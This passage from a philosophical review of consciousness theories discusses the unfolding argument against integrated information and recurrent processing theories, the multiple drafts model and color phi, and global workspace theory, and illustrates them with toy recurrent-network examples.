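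The argument is supposed to spare theories that define consciousness by a function, such as making a content available throughout the brain, monitoring one's own mental states or predicting sensory input. Doerig and colleagues think feedforward networks could perform all of these. If a defender of one of these theories insisted that consciousness also requires recurrence itself, the argument would apply to that theory too. Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may be a good marker of consciousness in people, because brains have to fit inside skulls and recurrent networks usually need fewer neurons.

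Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, made the argument part of a checklist and applied it to 13 theories. One criterion is that a theory must explain cases with both a conscious and an unconscious version. In masking, for instance, people see a briefly shown arrow on some trials and not on others, but it affects their reaction times either way. Another criterion, as SelfAwarePatterns' *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020) summarizes it, concerns theories that, taken literally, a network of a dozen neurons could satisfy. The two-unit loop already raised this problem for recurrent processing theory.

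### Whether reports are the only evidence

Defenders of IIT accept that a feedforward system could behave like a conscious one. In 2014, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* presented a feedforward network that matched a recurrent one over at least four time steps by passing each unit's state down a chain with one node per step. It classified only the recurrent network as conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* likewise concludes that digital computers might perform every function that conscious people perform, yet experience nothing.

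They do dispute that this makes the theory unscientific. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, consider their opponents' approach a kind of behaviorism. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), their reply starts instead from the link between experience and report that everyone knows first-hand. Larissa Albantakis argues that researchers can infer to the best explanation, as they do elsewhere in science. Evidence from people that ties consciousness to recurrence would be some reason to doubt that a feedforward robot is conscious, whatever it says. Niccolò Negro likewise thinks theories should be built on evidence from humans.

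*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) answers that experience can be measured only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. It also argues that IIT undermines itself. IIT takes its basic axioms from what people report about their experience, but if Φ can vary while those reports stay the same, experience has no influence on the reports and they can't be trusted.

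Albantakis's argument is still reasonable for humans. Researchers can disrupt recurrent processing in volunteers and ask whether their experience changed, without assuming any theory. Such experiments could show that human brains need recurrence for consciousness. They wouldn't show whether a feedforward replacement could also support consciousness, which is the question for artificial networks. A robot's reports might be less convincing because it doesn't resemble people, but that difference isn't evidence that the robot experiences nothing.

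The unfolding argument may also count against theories that define consciousness by an internal function. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a robot that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could behave just like a person without any of the same thought processes. If only inputs and outputs count as evidence, researchers can't tell whether a conversation comes from those thought processes or from a table, so these theories become untestable too. Herzog and colleagues reply that if a theory defines its function properly, the table performs that function as well. But then "function" means little more than behavior, and most functionalists want it to include how a system gets from input to output.

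How finely one describes a function thus determines which theories survive. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classifies recurrent processing theory as functionalist because it treats the pattern of causal connections as one of a system's functions. In *C-Wars*, Ganesh (2020) defends a broad class of functionalist theories against a generalized form of the argument. But in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig later objected to one functional proposal on similar grounds, that a system could perform the proposed functions without being conscious.

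### Interfering with the copy

Usher (2021), in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, questions the second premise. A feedforward network might match a recurrent network's outputs but not the timing of its activity or its reaction to damage.

Kanai and Ma (2026) make the point about interference precise in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They compare a loop of two binary variables with its unrolled copy, but the point also applies to a and b. In the loop, holding b at 0 for the whole run takes one intervention on one unit, and a stays at 1. In the copy, no single unit corresponds to b. Holding b₂ at 0 brings a₃ down to 1 but leaves a₄ at 1.5, so one has to intervene on the other copies of b separately.

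Kanai and Ma conclude that the loop and its copy share an input-output function but not a causal organization. This is correct, but Doerig and colleagues never denied it, since premise 3 makes an exception for experiments that examine a system's internal workings. The dispute is over whether the difference in causal organization is relevant to experience. Kanai and Ma leave that open and don't claim that their two-variable loop is conscious.

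Learning makes a feedforward copy of a recurrent network harder to build. In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (preprint 2025, journal version 2026), O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger prove that a static feedforward network can't be functionally equivalent to a recurrent network whose connections change quickly as it runs. Schurger had helped devise the unfolding argument. The three researchers conclude only that the argument gives no reason to stop investigating whether consciousness requires recurrence or changing connections.

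The word "static" matters because, for a run of known length, an engineer could treat each changing weight as one more number to update at every step and include copies of it in the chain, if the chain's units can multiply. The result also doesn't affect networks like Ernst and colleagues', whose weights stay fixed while they run.

### Playing a brain back to itself

An unrolled copy keeps the dependence of each step on the one before. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine taking that away while keeping all the activity. They record every neuron's firing while a woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Then they change her brain in three steps and ask after each one whether she still experiences green:

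1. Electrodes force every neuron to repeat its recorded firing and override whatever the other neurons send it. She presses the button again.
2. The experimenters block all the connections between the neurons in her brain. Every neuron still fires as before, because the electrodes control it.
3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex and keep it alive elsewhere, while the replay continues in both parts. They could go on cutting until her neurons lay scattered over a wide area.

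IIT implies that the subject loses consciousness at step 1, when her neurons stop affecting each other. Recurrent processing theory is harder to apply. Gidon and colleagues argue that if feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, nothing in the theory rules out experience in a scattered brain. A defender can say that the exchange of signals matters in itself, but then the subject has already lost consciousness at step 1, while all her connections are intact. Blocking them at step 2 would make a difference only if connections could contribute to experience without affecting any neuron's firing. It is hard to see how they could, unless something at the synapses other than the firing is involved.

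A replay of the two-unit loop reproduces the results of the computation without performing it. If we force a to repeat 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and b to repeat 0, 1, 1, 1.5, we can cut the connections between them without changing any of these numbers. But if the input had been 2 instead of 1, the loop and its unrolled copy would both have ended with b at 3, while the replay would still have ended with b at 1.5.

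Gidon and colleagues think that functionalist theories are compatible with consciousness during the replay, since the electrodes could reproduce the pattern of activity by which a content spreads through the brain. This seems doubtful, because a content is available to a process only if the process would respond differently to a different content. During the replay, the woman would press the button for green even if the light had turned red. None of her neurons depends on any other, so no content is available to any process in her brain.

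They also compare the brain to the heart, which would still pump blood if electrodes replayed the activity of its cells. But pumping depends only on how the heart muscle contracts. A calculator that displays a recorded 4 no matter which keys you press isn't adding, even though it lights up exactly as it did when someone entered 2 + 2.

Visual implants, which stimulate the visual cortex of blind people, might not settle the matter. Gidon and colleagues note that if experience depends on neurons affecting one another, an implant that controlled too many of them could reduce conscious vision instead of improving it. But patients' reports might not reveal this, as with the feedforward sound implant. If the visual implant reproduced normal firing exactly, the rest of the brain would receive its usual signals, and the patient would say the usual things.

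The homunculus objection applies more clearly to the replay. The recording explains why each neuron fires when it does, but it came from a brain that had already responded to the light, so using the replay to explain seeing leaves that brain's response unexplained. Connections help explain seeing by making one unit's activity depend on another's. The unrolled copy has such connections and the replay doesn't, even though all the numbers match.

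### One explanation for both networks

The same goes for a network that does something useful. Unrolling Ernst and colleagues' two-layer network with feedback over its four steps gives a feedforward chain with four copies of each layer. The chain would give the same labels and make the same corrections, as long as we read out its answer at each step. If adding and rectifying numbers explains the corrections in the loop without an inner viewer, it also explains them in the chain.

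Recurrent processing theory might still imply that only the looped version could be conscious. IIT, however, applies to physical systems rather than programs. The same chip can run either version of the network, and unrolling the code doesn't change the chip's wiring, so a loop in the program needn't correspond to a loop in the hardware. There may be good reasons to think that experience requires a physical loop, but the unrolled version's having a last layer doesn't support that view.

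## Multiple drafts and the absence of a single hand-off

A network's last layer doesn't have to be a viewer. In "Time and the Observer" (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne made the stronger claim that no stage of the brain's processing is the last one before consciousness. They rejected the idea that a content becomes conscious by arriving at a particular place in the brain, so that the order of arrival fixes the order in which a person experiences things.

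Over long distances, the order in which signals arrive explains the order in which people experience them. People see distant fireworks before they hear them because the light arrives first. This explanation is much harder to apply inside the head. The brain takes longer to process a flash than a sound, and people take 30 to 40 milliseconds longer to press a button in response to the flash. But the experience presumably comes before the button press, somewhere between the sense organs and the finger. If signals from a flash reach one brain area before those from a sound but reach another area after them, the explanation has to specify which area's order of arrival determines the order of experience.

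Dennett and Kinsbourne answer that neither does. A *hand-off* is the step at which a representation passes from the process that forms it to the processes that use it. In a brain with a Cartesian theater, the most important hand-off would be from everything that prepares the show to whatever is conscious of it. The multiple drafts model has no such hand-off.

### Contents that need fixing only once

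According to the model, specialized parts of the brain settle different features of a scene at different times. Once a part has settled a feature, the result doesn't have to go to a "master" discriminator to be judged again. Some results fade without a trace, while others affect what the person says, remembers or does, and later processing can revise any of them. At any moment the brain therefore holds several partial and sometimes conflicting versions of events, or drafts, none of which is definitive.

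A probe is anything that elicits a response from this process, such as a question or an instruction to press a button. Probes at different moments can produce different accounts of the same event. A very early probe may disrupt the processing it was meant to measure, and a probe the next day may elicit only a memory that has since been made more coherent.

The model also separates when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815, fifteen days after their governments signed a truce in Belgium. Suppose that news of the battle reached the British commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the truce on day 40. Because the letters were dated, he could tell that the truce came first without having to reenact the events in the right order.

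The brain can compare the timing of signals without attaching a time label to each one. To detect whether a spot is moving left or right, some circuit must be sensitive to which position the spot occupied first. In rabbits, cells in the retina can already do this. Once such a circuit has detected left-to-right motion, the result can travel to other parts of the brain at different speeds, as long as it arrives in time to be useful. Those parts don't need to compute the direction again.

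### The spot that changes color on the way

Dennett and Kinsbourne's main example is color phi, an illusion from an experiment that the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published in 1976. When two small spots up to 4 degrees of visual angle apart light up briefly, one after the other, people see a single spot move between the two places. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had asked Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colors. When a green spot followed a red one, people reported that the moving spot set off red and abruptly turned green about halfway across, and they could mark where it changed with a pointer.

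The green spot appeared 200 milliseconds after the red one. Until then, the brain had no information about where the red spot would seem to move or what color it would become. Yet people say they saw it turn green before it reached the green spot's position.

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two explanations. The Orwellian one is named after George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a government ministry rewrites the historical record. The Stalinesque one is named after Stalin's show trials, which presented false events to the public from the start.

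| | Orwellian | Stalinesque |
|---|---|---|
| Before the green spot registers | The person consciously sees a still red spot | The brain has detected the red spot, but the person isn't conscious of it yet |
| After the green spot registers | The person consciously sees a green spot, then the brain replaces both memories with a memory of movement | The brain adds the movement, then the person consciously sees a moving spot change color |
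| The person's report | "It moved and turned green" | "It moved and turned green" |

A reaction-time test in which people press a button as soon as they experience a red spot seems like it should settle the matter. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected people to press about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. Deliberate responses happen nearly as fast as the body permits, which leaves little room for a hidden delay of 200 milliseconds. People must therefore start the press before their brains have registered the green spot, which seems to show that they were already conscious of a stationary red one.

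But a Stalinesque theorist can reply that an unconscious detection of red triggered the press. On this view, the instruction had already prepared the brain to respond to red, and the experience came later. The button press fits both explanations, because each can explain what caused it.

The same thing happens in metacontrast, a kind of masking. A disc flashes on a screen, then a ring that fits closely around the place where the disc was. People say they saw only the ring, but they do better than chance when they have to guess whether there were two shapes. On an Orwellian account, they saw the disc and forgot it almost at once. On a Stalinesque account, the disc affected their guesses, but they were never conscious of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the brain first registers something with a circular outline, then gets good evidence of a ring, and settles on the ring alone. They see no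 reason to add that people were, or weren't, briefly conscious of the disc.

### Whether anything could decide between the stories

Dennett and Kinsbourne claim that no experiment could settle the dispute, not just that none has done so yet. Both sides can agree about every event in the brain, including when and where the mistaken content enters, and about what people say and how the illusion seems to them. They disagree only about whether the revision came before or after the moment of consciousness, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call "a difference that makes no difference".

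Several commentators accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, roughly the view that a question has no answer if nobody could ever check it. The two replied in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992) that they considered experiences to be real events in the brain, but that real events can lack sharp boundaries. For example, the British Empire learned of the truce in the War of 1812 between late December 1814 and the middle of January 1815. One can say when each official heard the news, but choosing one of those moments as the time the Empire found out would be arbitrary.

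To tell an Orwellian revision from a Stalinesque one, a theorist would need to time the onset of consciousness at least as precisely as the revision. Dennett and Kinsbourne allow that some property K distinguishes conscious events in the brain from unconscious ones. Their candidate for K is taking part in a temporarily dominant pattern of activity in the cortex. A content could take part briefly and weakly, and nothing would determine how long it had to do so to be conscious. Someone who proposed a property with a sharper onset would still have to explain why that onset was the start of the experience.

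Two computer programs can produce the same false record in different ways. One holds the red spot in a buffer until the green spot arrives, then writes "moved and turned green" in a log. The other writes "still red spot" immediately and overwrites it later. The final logs are identical, but an engineer can tell the programs apart by reading the logs after 100 milliseconds. Editing in advance and rewriting afterwards are therefore different mechanisms that an experiment can distinguish.

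This doesn't refute Dennett and Kinsbourne, because the engineer has learned only when each program wrote to its log. To draw a conclusion about consciousness from that, someone would have to show that whatever enters the log is conscious and whatever is still in the buffer isn't. An Orwellian could claim that the buffer was conscious all along, and a Stalinesque theorist could claim that the early log entry was unconscious.

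A theory of when consciousness begins might decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque stories. If Lamme is right that experience begins with recurrent processing, which usually starts within 150 milliseconds, people were probably conscious of a still red spot before the green one appeared, which would make the Orwellian story correct. A theory that placed consciousness later could favor the Stalinesque story.

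Dennett and Kinsbourne would ask how anyone could confirm such a theory, since the reports in color phi fit both accounts. If clear cases can decide doubtful ones, as Lamme thinks, a theory that explained the clear cases much better than its rivals would deserve some weight in the doubtful ones. A harder problem is that two theories could agree about all the clear cases and still place the onset of consciousness 100 milliseconds apart. So Dennett and Kinsbourne are right that reports and reaction times can't settle which account is correct, but they haven't shown that nothing ever could.

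Philosophers have continued to take sides between Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts. Hoerl's *Seeing Motion and Apparent Motion* describes a dispute between Rick Grush and Barry Dainton. Grush thinks the perceptual system keeps producing estimates of what has just happened and what is about to happen. An early estimate of a still flash gives way to a later one of a moving light, which makes his account Orwellian. Dainton thinks the still flash registers only preconsciously, which makes his account Stalinesque. He needs this claim because, in his view, people experience a sequence of events by having experiences in the same order, and an experience of a still flash can't also be the first part of an experience of a moving light.

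Neither the Orwellian nor the Stalinesque story relies on an experiment that times the onset of consciousness. Hoerl adds that both mistakenly assume that apparent motion feels just like real motion. Without that assumption, Hoerl thinks there is room for a third option, a direct realist account on which people perceive things in the world rather than mental stand-ins for them.

When the interval between the spots is somewhat longer, people report a different kind of apparent motion. They describe a still red spot, then a green one, and then a sense that the spot must have moved. These reports support a particular order of events, so the stalemate applies only to intervals short enough that people report smooth movement from the start.

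### Many small hand-offs

A brain without a central theater still has to pass results between its parts. If the motion area represented a spot as having moved but nothing else used the result, the person couldn't report the movement, remember it or reach for the spot. In their reply to the commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne call each local judgment a "micro-taking" and insist that it must affect action or other judgments. Dennett later compared consciousness to fame, which also depends on lasting effects.

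Researchers can place limits on when these hand-offs happen. Suppose someone sees a dog and says "dog". The content can't reach the brain's language areas until the visual system has identified the animal as a dog. Preparing to say a word takes about 100 milliseconds, so the content must arrive at least that long before the person speaks. If the person also points at the dog, the hand-off to the arm has its own limits.

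The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues found that people reacted to a stimulus at different times with their hand and with their voice. Dennett and Kinsbourne took this as evidence against a single place where the brain decides. They also noted that the hand response may have been easier because it matched the stimulus more naturally than the spoken response did. The experiment is therefore better evidence for separate routes to action than for any view about when people became conscious of the stimulus.

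A theorist might give up the idea that consciousness happens in a single place but keep the idea that each content becomes conscious at a single moment, when its activity rises above some threshold anywhere in the brain. Dennett and Kinsbourne think this is still a Cartesian theater if the order in which contents cross the threshold is taken to be the order of experience. An outside observer could time each crossing to the microsecond, but the timing would have no effect on the person unless something in the brain also detected it.

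The two-unit loop makes this easier to see. Unit a adds half of b's last value to 1, and unit b copies a's last value. We can add a probe that outputs "yes" if the unit it reads has a value above 1.2.

| Step | a | b | Probe on a | Probe on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | yes | yes |

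A probe on b outputs "no" at step 2 and "yes" at step 5. Both outputs are correct about b at the time, so correctness doesn't settle which of them, if either, is what the network saw. One reason to prefer the later output is that b is then closer to 2, the value it is approaching. But if the loop controlled a brake that had to respond by step 2, the brake would act on the "no", and the "yes" would come too late to affect it.

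It is just as hard to say when the network "found out" that its activity was above 1.2. Something that reads a could use this result from step 3 onward, and something that reads b from step 4 onward. The table contains all the facts about the timing, and none of them makes either step the real one. The probe only compares two numbers, so it isn't a viewer either.

So far, the probe has no effect on the loop. Probing a person usually does, because a question can change what they attend to. Suppose that a no at step 2 also resets b to 0. Then a is 1 at step 3 instead of 1.5, so b is 1 at step 4 instead of 1.5. Because of the first probe, a second probe on b at step 4 now gets a no instead of a yes.

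Ernst and colleagues' network also gave different answers to the same question at different steps, labeling a half-hidden 2 first as a 5 and then as a 2. An engineer may sensibly count only its last answer if later answers are usually more accurate. But it would be odd to infer that the network had been conscious of a 2 all along and misreported it, or that it had seen a 5 and then forgotten, because nothing in the calculation corresponds to either account.

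The question is harder to dismiss with people, because they sincerely claim to have had one experience and not another. The table describes the loop completely, but Dennett and his critics disagree about whether a similar table for a brain would leave out when an experience began.

### Painting in the gaps

Dennett (1992), in *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, argued against the common idea that the brain "fills in" what the senses leave out, because the brain may not need to do so if nobody inside it is watching. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, yet people looking at a blue wall with one eye see no hole in it. Many writers explain this by saying the brain fills in the missing blue.

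Dennett asked what this filling-in could consist of. A computer can store a colored picture as a bit-map, which records a color for every pixel. It can also use a method he compares to painting by numbers, which records the outline of each region and one color code for the whole region. Both record that the wall is blue all over, but only the bit-map has a separate value for each point. Seeing the wall as uniformly blue therefore doesn't show that the brain uses anything like a bit-map.

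Dennett's best example is wallpaper covered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. People who walk into the room seem to see all of them at once, but vision is sharp enough to recognize a face that small only at the center of the visual field. The brain identifies one or a few Marilyns, gets no evidence that the other blobs are different, and concludes that there are more of the same. It would be very surprising if it also produced a detailed copy of each. He states the general principle as "If no one is going to look at it, don't waste effort providing it."

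By the same principle, in color phi the brain only has to conclude that the spot moved and changed color, without producing pictures of the spot halfway across. Dennett did not claim to have proved that the brain never does more than draw that conclusion. He accepted that experiments could show whether the brain represents a region point by point, and he said it would be impressive if they detected a color spreading slowly across a region.

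The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran and the philosopher Patricia Churchland replied that the brain does fill in gaps. Part of their case concerned artificial blind spots. If people stare at one point while a gray square sits off to the side in a field of flickering texture, the texture seems to cover the square after a few seconds. Ramachandran and Churchland took such effects as evidence that the visual system represents the missing part instead of merely ignoring the gap.

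Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998), in *Finding out about filling-in*, reviewed the evidence and agreed that some filling-in is real. They describe an experiment by Paradiso and Nakayama that came close to what Dennett had said would impress him. People saw a bright disc for 16 milliseconds, followed by a grid of thin lines. If the lines came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disc, the disc's center looked much darker. If they came later, they had little effect. The farther the lines were from the disc's edge, the later they had to appear to have their greatest effect.

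These results fit the idea that brightness starts at a shape's edges and spreads inward, and that new lines can block its spread. At the estimated speed of 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second, brightness would take about 27 to 36 milliseconds to travel 4 degrees.

If larger areas take longer to fill, this is evidence of spreading. If a row of cells has a known color at each end and seven empty cells between them, and each empty cell can copy a neighbor only after that neighbor has a color, the gap closes from both sides in four steps. A gap of 15 cells takes eight. A program that puts one label on the whole region needs one step for either gap, though a labeling process that happened to be slower for large areas could look similar to spreading.

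In 1993, Dennett had also proposed his own test, which was to look for an effect that depends on the brain having represented the details and not just the conclusion. Pessoa and colleagues report several candidates. One involves an aftereffect in which people who have watched movement in one direction see still objects drift the other way. Murakami found that this aftereffect occurs even when the movement was only filled in across one eye's blind spot, and that people experience it in the matching part of the other eye's view. The brain must have represented movement there, though not necessarily point by point. However, an earlier study of the aftereffect from tilted stripes found that the part of the pattern filled in across the blind spot added nothing to it.

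Pessoa and colleagues deny that any of this brings back the theater. They think many scientists assume that vision has a final stage where brain activity matches the experience point for point, and they see no good reason to believe in one. Visual areas have so many connections in both directions that it isn't clear what "final" would mean. The brain can spread a brightness signal across a region without needing an inner observer to see the result.

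In a published response to the review, Dennett admitted that he had made errors because he didn't know about earlier research. But he pointed out that the eye rarely stays still for more than about 200 milliseconds, so an effect that takes seconds to develop can't explain how things normally look. This objection is strong against the artificial blind spots but weak against Paradiso and Nakayama's result, which appeared within 100 milliseconds. Dennett also restated the question as why people *believe* that a region is filled in. Real filling-in may be the cause in some cases but not in others.

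### Filling in for a reader

Dennett's principle was about what someone is going to look at, but a part of a network can use a representation without looking at it. So in networks where feedback completes an early layer, such as the predictive-coding network that Pang and colleagues tested on an illusory square, filling in a gap may be useful even if the network contains no viewer.

Suppose an early layer holds the row [1, 1, 0, 1, 1], which shows a bar with a gap in the middle. A later unit turns on if at least four cells are active, and it sends a 1 back to the middle cell, changing the row to [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The later unit had already detected the bar, so this change doesn't affect its output. But if another unit measures the longest unbroken run of 1s, its output rises from 2 to 5. The feedback has filled in the gap for that unit, which reads the row but doesn't see a bar.

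Without the unit that measures the run, completing the row would serve no purpose, as Dennett's principle implies. Researchers can test whether a real network uses what it fills in by blocking the feedback and seeing what changes. Feedback affected how Pang and colleagues' network classified the illusion, but this doesn't show that the filled-in brightness was responsible, because the feedback also changed other activity.

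There is some evidence that human brains use filled-in regions. In another response to Pessoa and colleagues, Greg Davis and Jon Driver described experiments with two gray segments on either side of a white bar. When depth cues made the segments look closer than the bar, people saw a transparent gray ellipse in front of it, with illusory gray across the middle. When the segments looked farther away, people saw an ellipse partly hidden behind the bar, with no illusory gray. Attention drawn to the segments spread to the middle region only when the ellipse appeared in front. Davis and Driver concluded that the filled-in color made attention spread.

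Dennett and Kinsbourne had already allowed for such cases in 1992, when commentators pointed out that some brain processes pass through intermediate states. In one experiment by the psychologist Roger Shepard, people saw illusory movement of a bar and judged whether a spot had flashed before or after the bar passed a certain point. A representation of the bar's path could be the basis for that judgment. Dennett and Kinsbourne accepted this. They regarded the representation as a conclusion the brain had reached, which other processes could use to draw further conclusions, and denied that it was evidence laid out for a later act of conscious seeing.

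The multiple drafts model also describes a feedback network well. The later layers reach a provisional conclusion, the early layer changes to fit it, and the later layers respond to the change. They may make the same discrimination twice, but under the model this repetition is possible rather than necessary.

### Motion and color in the early visual cortex

*Apparent Motion* (Gillard and Lambert, 2023) uses filling-in to argue that experience does have a place and a time in the brain. It cites brain scans in which activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) and its neighbor V2 corresponds to the illusory motion and color that people report. These areas map the visual field, and the activity appears in the parts of the maps that match where people see the illusion. Scalp recordings also link the start and duration of this activity to the experience of motion. Gillard and Lambert think feedback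 from V4 and V5, areas that specialize in color and motion, helps produce the activity.

They conclude that the experience begins when this activity begins, and that the multiple drafts model is wrong to separate the timing of brain processes from the timing of what people experience. They also expect patterns of activity in the visual cortex to solve the homunculus regress. Their work is a conference abstract that gives conclusions without the measurements behind them, so it is hard to judge how closely the timings match.

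If the results hold up, they count against Dennett's guess that the brain doesn't represent the spot along its path. They count less against the rest of the model, because Dennett and Kinsbourne always held that researchers can find where and when the brain fixes each content. In a note to their 1992 article, they even considered that activity in MT, also called V5, might be the brain's conclusion that a spot moved. They thought it would be a mistake to ask whether such activity was a reaction to an experience or a step toward one, and they could say the same about activity in V1 and V2.

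The timing of color phi also makes the proposed match harder to interpret. The first time someone sees the two spots, the brain can't represent the change to green until the green spot has registered. So any activity that represents the spot halfway across comes after the green spot has appeared, although people experience the spot as being halfway across before it arrives. The activity could still occur in the same order as the experience if the whole sequence ran late, but that would be the Stalinesque account. An Orwellian could answer that the same activity rewrites an earlier experience of a stationary red spot. Showing that the activity corresponds to what people report wouldn't settle which account is right. If the spots alternate many times, the brain could learn to anticipate the next one, so the activity might start earlier.

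As for the regress, feedback from V5 to V1 can explain how a representation of motion forms without an inner viewer, but not how the person comes to say "it moved". That requires activity in the visual cortex to affect the parts of the brain that control speech, and Gillard and Lambert's proposal needs this hand-off as much as Dennett and Kinsbourne's does.

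## The global workspace as a hand-off by selection and broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, a content first enters a shared store of limited capacity, and many specialized processes can then use it at once. The hand-offs to speech, memory and action therefore share a starting point, whereas in the multiple drafts model they are separate and have none.

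Baars pictured these processes as working unconsciously and in parallel, with one recognizing faces, for example, while another keeps the body upright. The idea that consciousness has to do with what such processes share with each other is older than his theory. Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, traces it to John McCarthy's 1959 comments on Pandemonium, a design for a program made of many simple "demons". McCarthy suggested that what goes on inside the demons could correspond to unconscious thought, and what they shout to each other to conscious thought.

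Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed a version of the theory for the brain, called the global neuronal workspace. Their workspace consists of neurons with long fibers that connect distant areas of the cortex. These neurons are most common in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and in parts of the parietal and temporal cortex. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, restate the theory while commenting on a study of a language model. The main steps are these:

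1. Specialized processes form many representations at once, all of them unconscious.
2. Attention selects one, because it is strong or because it suits the current task.
3. Workspace neurons excite one another, so activity for the selected content suddenly grows and then sustains itself. This is ignition, and it happens about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus.
4. The long fibers broadcast the content to processes for speech, memory, reasoning and action, and back to the areas that first formed it.

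The representations compete only in the sense that admitting one keeps others out. Dehaene and Naccache cite two kinds of evidence for this bottleneck. People busy with one task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume, and when two tasks come in quick succession, the first can delay awareness of the second stimulus by hundreds of milliseconds. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, grew out of a debate between defenders of rival theories. In it, Dehaene's side accepts that global workspace theory would be in trouble if people could experience two incompatible contents at the same moment.

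### Which step makes a content conscious

On this theory, ignition is a better candidate than selection for what makes a content conscious. Selection isn't enough, because a person can attend closely to a stimulus that is too weak to cause ignition. Dehaene and Naccache write that what people call being conscious of information is just its entry into the workspace. But they mean access consciousness, so the content must also have become available for use. In a healthy brain, ignition and availability go together, because the neurons that sustain a content also send it out.

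A thought experiment can separate ignition from global availability. Suppose a surgeon cut every fiber from the workspace to the other processes, while the workspace neurons went on exciting one another as before. The content would still ignite, but nothing outside the workspace could use it. Because the theory equates consciousness with global availability, it seems to imply that the patient would not be conscious of the content. Consciousness would then consist in availability, and ignition would be how human brains make a content available.

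Content can be available in the workspace without every process acting on it. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) gives the example of recognizing a tiger. The word "tiger" and a plan to run away both become available in the workspace, but the person speaks or runs only if the processes for speech or movement are connected to the workspace at that moment.

Dennett largely accepts the workspace theory, but he thinks being available isn't enough to make a content conscious. He compares consciousness to fame. In his example, Jim's first novel is about to make him famous, a magazine has put his picture on its next cover, and a television host has booked him. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco, nobody pays attention to anything else for a month, and Jim stays unknown because the publicity doesn't have its usual effects. Dennett thinks that a content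 likewise isn't conscious unless it has the usual effects on memory, speech and later thought, and that it can't be conscious for a few milliseconds and leave no trace.

He also warns against treating arrival in the workspace as the *cause* of consciousness. Someone could accept all four steps and still suppose that global availability then produces something else, such as an inner glow or a showing to the self. This would put the Cartesian theater back at the end of the process. Jim's fame, if he had achieved it, would have consisted in people recognizing him and buying his book, not in an extra event that caused them to do so.

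The comparison with fame shows that Dennett's view is coherent, but not that it is true. Many people, including Ned Block, think there is more to seeing red than its effects, whereas nobody thinks this about fame. Dennett answers that a supposed experience with no wider influence looks just like a content that might have become conscious but didn't, and he sees no reason to posit a third category. He and Cohen had the same disagreement with defenders of local theories over the isolated color area.

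### An audience that sees nothing

Baars explained his theory by comparing the mind to a theater, which invited the charge that he had built a Cartesian theater. In his comparison, a spotlight falls on one part of a dark stage, and whatever it lights up is conscious. The audience in the dark receives information from the bright spot, while a director and a playwright behind the scenes shape what happens there. The encyclopedia article *Global workspace theory* quotes Baars's answer: "You don't have a little self sitting in the theatre". He also argued that a theater is an arrangement that gets things done, and pointed out that Dennett himself had not made the accusation.

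In the Cartesian theater that Dennett criticizes, the show becomes conscious because a member of the audience appreciates it. Baars's audience, by contrast, consists entirely of unconscious processes that read the content on the stage, and that content is conscious because so many of them can use it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne rejected both the viewer and the idea of a place where contents must arrive. The brain version of the workspace partly escapes the second objection, because its neurons are spread across many areas and the areas that first represented a content continue to represent it. Dennett stresses that contents can become famous "staying right where they are". But the theory still has a boundary between what is inside the workspace and what is outside it. This boundary is harmless if crossing it only changes which processes can use a content. As with any threshold, though, contents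 need not cross it in the order in which they are experienced.

Replacing one viewer with many doesn't by itself stop the regress. Suppose ten processes receive the content "red light". If each had to see the light in the full sense, there would be ten regresses instead of one. To avoid this, each process, like each layer of a network, has to do something simpler than seeing, such as starting to brake when it gets a certain signal.

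Dennett admits that fame raises the same problem, because a famous person is known to many conscious people. If the parts of the brain had to know about a content in that way, each would need a mind of its own. He therefore replaces fame with a weaker comparison, political influence or "clout". In some countries, a person can gain influence only by coming to the attention of a king, but Dennett thinks the brain has no king. He thinks a content gains influence by affecting many processes, each too simple to be aware of anything.

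Speech and planning are harder cases than braking. Unlike Cohen and Dennett's loudspeaker, a reader that speaks can choose a thought and put it into words. A theorist who left that ability unexplained would have hidden a homunculus among the readers. Dennett accepts this, and says that the problem of consciousness remains unsolved until someone has broken the brain's "executive" down into parts that work without supervision. The workspace theory explains how these parts could share information, but the parts themselves need a separate explanation.

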